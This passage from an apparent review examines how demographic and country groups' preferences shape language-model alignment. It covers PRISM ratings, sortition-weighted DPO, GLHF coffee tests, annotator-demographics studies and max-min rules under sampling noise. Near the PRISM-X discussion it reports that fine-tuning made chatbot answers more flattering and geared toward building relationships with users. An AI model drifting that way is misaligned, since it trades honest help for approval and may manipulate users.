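The adaptive rule had the best fairness and average scores, but plain averaging had the best score for the worst-served country. Srewa and colleagues say in their text that the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served group, with a score of 0.61, but in their table 0.61 is the rule's average score and 0.45 is its minimum.

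Of the four rules, the minimum rule did worst for the worst-served country, the one it is meant to protect. One possible reason is that the server takes the minimum separately on each question. The lowest-scoring country can change from one question to the next, so training may never concentrate on the country that does worst overall. Another possible reason is that noise in the predicted rewards can determine which country scores lowest.

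Another possible explanation is that the countries' interests do not conflict much. The maximum rule considers only the best-served country on each question, yet it had or tied for the highest worst-country Borda score when the researchers trained with either of the other two ranking rewards. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. They report no margins of error for these scores, and many of the gaps between rules are only 0.01 to 0.03, so the order of the rules is uncertain.

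### How the sample changes the preferred model

Survey answers show what people think about an issue, but not which chatbot replies they like. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each participant opened a conversation on a topic of their choice, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see.

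Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. The dataset covers 8,011 conversations and links every rating to the participant's demographic profile. It includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and were more often White, Western and educated than the world's population.

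The case studies measure human approval directly by comparing how existing models rank when different people supply the ratings. They don't train a policy. The choices they compare are group-blind, because everyone gets the same model.

The researchers counted how often each model's reply beat each other model's, then simulated a random walk that tends to move from losing models to winning ones. They scored each model by how often the walk visited it. Across samples of 100 people, the top position was spread fairly evenly among the ten leading models, so two developers who each hired 100 annotators from this pool could easily have picked different models.

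Rankings also changed with the participants' region. Compared with the overall ranking:

- Among participants in the United States, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places.
- In Asia, the seven-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places.
- In Africa, Mistral 7B rose seven places.

Regional taste is only one possible cause. The regional samples are smaller than the whole, and chance alone changes the order of the leading models in samples of 100. People in different regions also talk about different things. For example, participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Topic matters because Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Kirk and colleagues limited this problem by using only participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, but topics can still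 differ within a type.

In another case study, researchers repeatedly drew a small group of people, found the model the group rated highest on average, and calculated how the wider population had rated that model. Each group consisted of either 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative national sample, or 100 people who were all male, all White or all aged 45 and over.

Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the population rated lower. In the American data, samples of 100 men also led to worse results for the population than representative samples of 100. But samples of 100 White participants led to better results for the population on average, while leaving non-White participants worse off.

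This last result shows that estimating the average accurately can conflict with protecting a minority. A likely explanation is that White participants were the majority and so contributed most to the average. A sample drawn only from them measures the majority's preferences with less noise and loses only information about people who have little effect on the average. A developer who judged samples by average approval would have had a reason to leave the minority out.

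No model suited most people in most conversations. In the American sample, the model that participants chose most often won 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, compared with the 25% expected from choosing at random among four replies. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The same person may prefer one model on recipes and another on religion, however, so the figure doesn't show that 55% of people have a lasting preference for another model.

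### A training panel that matches the population

One way to address the sample's influence is to correct the sample and keep the pooled objective. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did this with the PRISM ratings in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. *Sortition* is the random selection of citizens for a public task, such as serving in a citizens' assembly. These assemblies often use quotas to make their members resemble the population.

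The researchers set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas, within a tolerance of 10%, had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. Many panels of this size are possible, so the researchers built a lottery over them that applies Sen's leximin rule to the raters' chances of selection instead of to utilities.

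They used the lottery in two ways. The *hard panel* is a single draw, and training uses only its members' comparisons. The *soft panel* keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Let $L_i$ be the average DPO loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $q_i$ the rater's chance of selection and $k$ the size of the panel. For a randomly drawn panel $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i L_i$$

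The left side is the hard panel's loss averaged over all possible draws, and the right side is the soft panel's loss. Both versions divide by the number of comparisons each rater made, so raters who made more comparisons no longer get more weight.

Neither version is group-wise. Demographics determine how much each rater counts, after which DPO pools the comparisons as usual. The trained policy is group-blind.

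The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained models on all the PRISM ratings without weights, and on the ratings from PRISM's own representative sample of 230 Americans. They evaluated the models against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier project by Huang and co-authors. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the models' answers five times per question. No person rated the answers, so the rankings reflect a language model's judgement of how well the answers fit principles chosen by the public.

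The table gives the results for the largest model. An answer earned 4 points for first place among the five and none for last:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All ratings, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 1.49 |

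The order was the same for the two smaller models. The hard-panel model beat the unweighted one in 61.8% of direct comparisons, and the soft-panel model did so in 52.0%.

Sana and colleagues attribute the improvement to demographic representation, but the difference between the two panels makes this doubtful. The soft panel has the same target as an average hard panel and uses ten times as much data. If matching the population were the main cause, the soft panel should have done about as well as the hard panel. Its win rate against the unweighted model is two percentage points above an even split, and part of that may come from giving each rater an equal say, which the unweighted run does not do.

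Something else must explain the hard panel's larger lead. The panel was drawn only once and may have happened to include raters whose tastes fit the constitution. Every model also received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's comparisons. Training on the smaller datasets had changed the models' weights more, so the researchers retrained with fewer updates to equalize the change. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. The researchers did not draw a second panel, and their confidence intervals cover variation between GPT-5.2's rankings but not between panels or training runs.

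The panel also may not represent Americans well, since only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States. Another 27 took part from the United Kingdom, and a British rater could fill an American quota for age or religion. Quotas on seven attributes evidently do not guarantee that the panel holds the population's values. Even so, this panel scored higher on an American constitution than a sample of Americans did.

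### Coffee ratings from overlapping groups

Of these studies, only the coffee test of GLHF by Brodkey and colleagues compares group-conditioned and group-blind policies using human ratings. The test uses data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups and used the other 3,369 for the test.

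The six overlapping groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their coffee expertise at 4 or below, parents, and people who work from home. For each respondent in the training data, the researchers generated one comparison from the ratings, with the higher-rated coffee as the winner. The methods used the comparisons but not the ratings. A policy here is a set of probabilities for serving the four coffees, and the researchers scored each policy on the ratings of people outside the training data.

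They limited every policy to a KL divergence of 0.5 from a reference that serves each coffee a quarter of the time. Under this limit, no coffee can have a probability above about 73%. The table shows the highest distortion in any group, measured against the group's own best fixed probabilities:

| Method | Uses groups | Worst-group distortion | Welfare relative to the group's best |
|---|---|---|---|
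| GLHF | Yes | 1.08 | 93% |
| Untrained reference | No | 1.12 | 89% |
| GLHF with one group for everyone | No | 1.25 | 80% |
| Nash learning | No | 1.28 | 78% |

Training on everyone's comparisons was therefore worse for the worst-off group than serving coffee at random. This happened because, across the six pairs of coffees, the preferences of older people, women and people with less expertise conflicted with those of the respondents as a whole. Both population-wide methods moved probability towards the coffees that the population preferred, which raised average welfare but made these groups less likely to be served coffees they liked.

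In a simpler case, 80% of people value coffee D at 0.8 and coffee A at 0.4, and the other 20% value them the other way round. Always serving D gives an average value of 0.72, compared with 0.6 for choosing by coin flip. But the minority gets 0.4 when D is always served and 0.6 from the coin flip, while always serving A would give it 0.8. The minority's distortion, which is 0.8 divided by the value it gets, is 2 under the better-informed policy of always serving D and 1.33 under the coin flip.

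Serving answers at random works as a safeguard only when every option is tolerable to most people. A random reference policy did worst in the persona study, where two of the six answers were false. A language model's untrained reference policy may be closer to that case, since it can produce many answers that no group wants.

Using the groups did not worsen results for the population as a whole here. For all respondents together, GLHF had a distortion of 0.99, compared with 1.01 for each of the two population-wide methods. A distortion below 1 means that GLHF did slightly better than the best fixed probabilities, which is possible because its policy can depend on the group. GLHF also kept its advantage when the researchers added errors to the comparisons. At a sharpness of 4, its worst-group distortion was 1.09, compared with 1.27 for Nash learning. When GLHF used the same randomly drawn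 pairs as Nash learning, its worst-group distortion was still 1.11.

When choices were much noisier, at a sharpness of 1 or below, GLHF on random pairs did slightly worse than the untrained reference. With this much noise, about 3,000 comparisons, one per person, contain too little information to improve on serving each coffee equally. The problem is worse for small groups, such as people aged 45 and over, who number only about 435 in the training data.

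The size of the benefit also depends on how Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups. They chose them by judgement, looking for some whose preferences differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data before setting respondents aside, so they call the study exploratory. The result shows that some familiar demographic labels can mark real differences in taste, but it doesn't show that a typical label would do so or would predict what any one member of a group prefers.

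## How much disagreement country and demographic labels explain

Separate rewards for each group are useful only if a person's group says something about that person's choices. Brodkey and colleagues found groups like this among coffee drinkers, but they had looked for them. To see how much a label can explain, take one pair of answers. Let $P_g$ be the share of group $g$ that prefers the first answer, $\alpha_g$ the group's share of the annotators, and $\bar P$ the overall share. The variance of people's choices splits into two parts:

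$$\bar P(1-\bar P) \;=\; \sum_g \alpha_g\,(P_g-\bar P)^2 \;+\; \sum_g \alpha_g\,P_g(1-P_g)$$

The variance in answers is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. If 80% of one country and 20% of an equally large one prefer taking in an elderly mother, the variance between countries is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, so country explains 36% of the variance. If the figures are 55% and 45%, country explains 1%. The variance within groups includes careless answers as well as lasting differences in taste.

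A label can therefore help even when most of the variation lies within groups. In the example, country explained 36% of the variation, and naming it still raised the share of users who got the advice they preferred from 50% to 80%. The evidence on how much real labels explain differs between text ratings, opinion surveys and preferences between chatbot answers.

### Ratings of offensiveness and safety

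Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how well age, gender, race and education predict a person's rating of a text. They combined five datasets, which cover intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations and contain about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 annotators. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, the text plus the annotator's four attributes, or the text plus a number that identified the annotator.

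For new texts rated by annotators seen in training, demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, but each annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the ID number made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, the ID number could not help and the attributes barely did. The attributes should have helped more if the model had learned how, say, older people rate texts.

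The researchers explain the contrast by separating annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. The attributes helped mainly with annotators whose combination was unique. In the intimacy data, for example, only one annotator was an Asian woman aged 35–39 with a graduate degree, so her attributes identified her as well as an ID number would. The model had mostly learned the habits of individual annotators rather than those of demographic groups.

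This result doesn't cover country, because all the annotators were from the United States. Before its test on new annotators, the offensiveness model learned from only 183 people, which is a small sample for finding a weak demographic pattern. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and co-authors that found the opposite, that demographics improved predictions and identifying numbers made them worse.

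Groups can differ on average even when labels predict individuals badly. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, measured average differences in three of the same five datasets, and compared them with what language models do when a prompt tells them to rate a text as a member of a group. They tested 23 models. The table gives some of their results on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25. The last column covers only instruction-tuned models, the versions trained to follow requests:

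| Task | Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Shift when the prompt names the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The largest real difference for any race or gender was 0.052, about a fifth of a step on the rating scale. If Black annotators made up a tenth of the pool and ratings of the same text had a standard deviation of one step, whether an annotator is Black would explain about 0.5% of the variance. This is consistent with the poor predictions for unseen annotators in Orlikowski and colleagues' test.

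The prompted models exaggerated some differences between groups, produced others that don't exist and reversed one. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings less like those of real Black annotators than they were with no profile. With a profile, the ratings of models without instruction tuning moved closer to every group's on average, but partly because the profile corrected errors they made for all groups. Developers who can't recruit enough members of a group can't safely replace them with a prompted model, because the reward learned for that group might then reflect a stereotype.

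Averages over all texts can hide larger differences on particular ones. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that identity matters most when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic remarks. Such differences matter more for a reward model than a uniform shift in a group's scores, which would leave the group's comparisons between texts unchanged. A uniform shift would matter for a filter that blocks everything above a fixed score.

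Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for differences between demographic groups on particular conversations in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They took each group's majority label on every conversation and fitted simple rules that reproduced those labels. The Millennials' labels, unlike those of older raters, produced a rule that a conversation is unsafe if it presents a false claim as true and the chatbot is kind and changes the subject. The rule applied to a conversation in which the user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot later asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Raters with a college education objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice, while raters with less education considered it safe.

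These differences are easier to interpret than a shift in an average, but majority labels can exaggerate the gap between groups because they ignore how narrow a majority is. Majority labels can also differ by chance. If two groups of 41 raters, each a third of the dataset, came from one population in which 60% would call a reply unsafe, their majority labels would still differ about 17% of the time.

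Some of the disagreement also came from how raters read the instructions rather than from their values. Oesterling and colleagues found raters who marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe because it changed the subject instead of refusing, which the instructions did not clearly allow or forbid. If one group misreads the instructions more often, a group reward will treat the mistake as that group's preference. Carelessness could also contribute, because the rules came from all 123 raters. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, the DICES creators' filter for low-quality raters leaves 104. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their group results to predict an individual's decisions.

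### Opinion surveys

Country labels seem to explain more of the disagreement in opinion surveys. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the World Values Survey, which has more than 1,000 respondents in each of 66 countries. For 144 questions, they asked language models to state what percentage of respondents would choose each option, then gave a score from 0 to 1 for how closely this matched each country's actual percentages. The score is lower when more answers would have to change, or change by more along the answer scale, to make the two distributions equal.

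DeepSeek-R1, one of the models, scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt, which puts it 0.10 away from the American answers and 0.21 away from the Egyptian ones. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so the two countries must be at least 0.11 apart on average, or a third of a step on a question with four options. The real distance could be much larger, since the model may differ from the two countries in different ways.

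Naming the country in the prompt also worked better for these survey questions than naming a race or gender did for offensiveness ratings. Telling the model to answer as someone from the country raised the average score across eight models from 0.81 to 0.84 for China and from 0.84 to 0.86 for Germany. With questions in the local language and five examples of the country's real answers, the scores reached 0.88 and 0.89. However, national survey results are public, so the models may have partly recalled them.

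Countries can differ from each other even when people within each country disagree. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another of equal size agree with a statement, the two majorities are on opposite sides, but country explains only 4% of the variance in responses. Liu and colleagues compare whole distributions, which doesn't separate variation between countries from variation within them.

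An opinion about an issue is also different from a preference between two replies. Two people who disagree about abortion might both prefer a reply that sets out the main positions. People might also want replies of different length or tone even when they share an opinion. Rewards fitted to each group's survey answers, as in the tests on GlobalOpinionQA, could therefore differ between countries whose people want similar replies from a chatbot.

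### Advice and chatbot answers

Choosing between pieces of advice is closer to what a chatbot has to do. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to a frightened team. In each pair, one action showed a trait, such as empathy or assertiveness, and the other showed its opposite. Ten people from a pool of 550 chose between the actions for each request, giving about 23,000 choices.

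Demographic groups chose assertive and empathetic actions at nearly the same rates. English and American raters both chose the assertive action 49% of the time and the empathetic one 42% of the time, and their largest difference on any trait was four percentage points. Women and men differed by at most two points. The largest difference between age groups was on empathy, where people aged 18–34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time and those aged 45–54 chose it 41% of the time. If these two groups were equally large, age would explain less than 0.5% of the variance in that choice.

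But each figure is an average over hundreds of situations. If English raters favoured confronting a boss but not a neighbour, and American raters favoured the reverse, both could choose the assertive action 49% of the time while disagreeing about every case. A group reward would then be useful, but these averages would not reveal the disagreement. Only about 7% of the choices came from people outside England and the United States, so the country comparison also offers little guidance on questions such as care for an elderly parent, where other countries may differ more.

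Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested preferences between chatbot answers directly. They invited back people who had rated chatbots for the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and 530 from 52 countries took part. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1;
- the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together;
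- the same model after training that also learned a short code for each person from that person's ratings;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the user, either by demographics or by a summary of the user's past preferences.

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary one and to the one with a description in its prompt. The personalized model did only slightly better than the pooled one. It also made little difference whether the description contained only facts such as age or drew on the person's past conversations and ratings.

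This is the most direct evidence that pooling may lose little on everyday chatbot answers, but it does not test group rewards. The models with descriptions had no training on PRISM ratings, so their poor results don't show that demographics would be useless in a model trained on those ratings. The small gain from individual codes also doesn't limit what groups could gain, because PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person, and a group's reward can be trained on ratings from many people.

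Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences also ask different questions, so a model trained on pooled preferences can adapt to the question without knowing who asked it. Theory tends to leave out this advantage. Some of what the model learned may also appeal to almost everybody. Fine-tuning made its answers longer, more flattering and more geared toward building a relationship with the user, and the researchers worry about the long-term effects of rewarding these traits.

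They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from that person's profile. The simulated users ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real ones, but they predicted a person's individual judgements much less well than that person's own repeated judgements did. Compared with the participants, the simulated users were also more similar to one another and talked about different topics. Tests that rely on personas, such as Brodkey and colleagues' test on why the sky is blue, may therefore rank methods correctly overall but give a wrong estimate of how much people within a group differ.

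### Groups inferred from choices

If people's past ratings predict their judgements better than demographics do, developers might be better off inferring groups from choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Inferred groups can capture differences that no census category records, such as a preference for short answers, and nobody has to state their religion or race. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that annotators often disagreed with the majority, between 26% and 47% of the time across four content-moderation datasets.

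Unlike demographic labels, clusters are built from people's choices, so they always explain those choices, even random ones. If 100 people toss a coin to choose between two answers and developers group them by the answer they chose, the clusters explain all of the variance. Developers can detect this problem by testing the clusters on further choices by the same people, but that requires collecting more comparisons from each person and leaving some out of training. Also, a service often knows a new user's country from the first message, but it needs several of the user's choices to infer a cluster.

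It can also be hard to tell what a cluster means. Lai and colleagues describe each annotator by three numbers that summarize how far the person's labels depart from a language model's predictions, which lets them compare people who rated different texts. But someone who objects to swearing and someone who objects to insults against religion could get the same three numbers. A developer who clustered people by these numbers would then group the two together, even though they want different things.

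Using clusters instead of demographic labels also reduces accountability, which is a more serious loss. A regulator can ask how well a model serves people over 65, and an organization that represents them can dispute the answer. People don't know which cluster they belong to, so they can't object to how the model serves it. A result that is fair between clusters can also be unfair between countries. Suppose a policy gives one cluster an average reward of 4 and another 3, and that the higher-reward cluster includes 90% of country A but only 30% of country B. The countries then average 3.9 and 3.3. Developers can train on clusters and report results by country, but they must then collect the labels that clustering was supposed to make unnecessary.

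### Chance differences between small groups

With either kind of group, a rule that follows the lowest result can respond to chance. Suppose there are 20 groups, that exactly half of the people in every group prefer answer X to answer Y, and that each group supplies 100 comparisons. The observed share for X in one group then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

The lowest of 20 independent normal draws is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the lowest observed share will be about $50 - 1.87\times 5 \approx 41\%$. One group will seem to dislike X and another, at about 59%, will seem to favour it, although the true share is 50% in all 20 groups.

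The effect on the trained model can be large. Suppose the developers set Y's reward to zero in every group, the reference policy is equally likely to give either answer, and $\beta = 0.1$. Max-min training then follows the group at 41%, where X's reward is $\log(0.41/0.59)$, or about −0.36, and the policy gives X less than 3% of the time. If the developers set X's reward to zero instead, training would follow the group at 59%, and the policy would give X more than 97% of the time. Centring the rewards would roughly balance the two groups. The pooled estimate from all 2,000 comparisons has a standard error of only 1.1 points.

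Taubenfeld and colleagues' data contain a real example of this. The lowest figure in their demographic tables is 33%, the rate at which raters who gave their gender as "other" chose the action that showed emotion regulation. It comes from 18 ratings and has a standard error of nearly 12 points, so it is compatible with the rates for women (47%) and men (48%). A rule based on the minimum could still treat these few raters as a group with distinctive needs.

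The expected lowest share depends on both the number of groups and the size of each:

| Identical groups | 100 comparisons each | 400 each | 1,600 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.2% | 47.1% | 48.5% |
| 20 | 40.7% | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

These figures assume independent comparisons. If each group's 100 comparisons come from five people who each judge 20 similar pairs and give the same answer every time, the group has only five independent opinions. There is then a 47% chance that at least one of the 20 groups will be unanimous against X.

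Collecting more comparisons is the most direct way to reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many. To bring the expected lowest share within one percentage point of the truth, each of the 20 groups needs about 8,700 comparisons, all on the same pair of answers. Reward models need fewer because they learn from many prompts at once, but it is still hardest to collect enough comparisons from small groups, as with GLHF, unless developers specifically recruit their members. PRISM, which made an unusual effort to recruit widely, averages 20 people per country.

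*Shrinkage* gets more out of the same data by moving each group's estimate towards the pooled one:

$$\hat P_g^{\text{shrunk}} = w_g\,\hat P_g + (1-w_g)\,\hat P_{\text{pool}}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 0.25/n_g}$$

Here $\hat P_g$ is the observed share in group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of comparisons, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true shares. The term $0.25/n_g$ is the sampling variance for an evenly divided group. Developers can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed shares. For the 20 identical groups, this estimate should be close to zero, so every group's estimated share moves most of the way back to 50%. If the true shares varied with a standard deviation of five points, $w_g$ would be one half and the lowest share would move from 41% to about 45%.

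Shrinkage causes the largest errors for small groups whose preferences actually differ from everyone else's. Suppose only 20% of a group prefer X, the pooled share is 50%, and $\tau$ is again five points. With 400 comparisons, the group's estimate is 26%, close to the truth. With 25 comparisons, it is 44%, nearly what pooling would give, so the group looks almost evenly divided even though its members prefer Y four to one.

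Using fewer groups has a similar drawback. Merging the 20 groups into five raises the expected lowest share from about 41% to 47%, because there are fewer chances of an extreme result and each group has four times the data. But if the group with 20% support for X is merged with three evenly divided groups of the same size, support in the merged group is 42.5%, and its reward model no longer reflects that a quarter of its members strongly favour Y. Developers could merge only groups that make similar choices, but 25 comparisons per group would often be too few to identify them.
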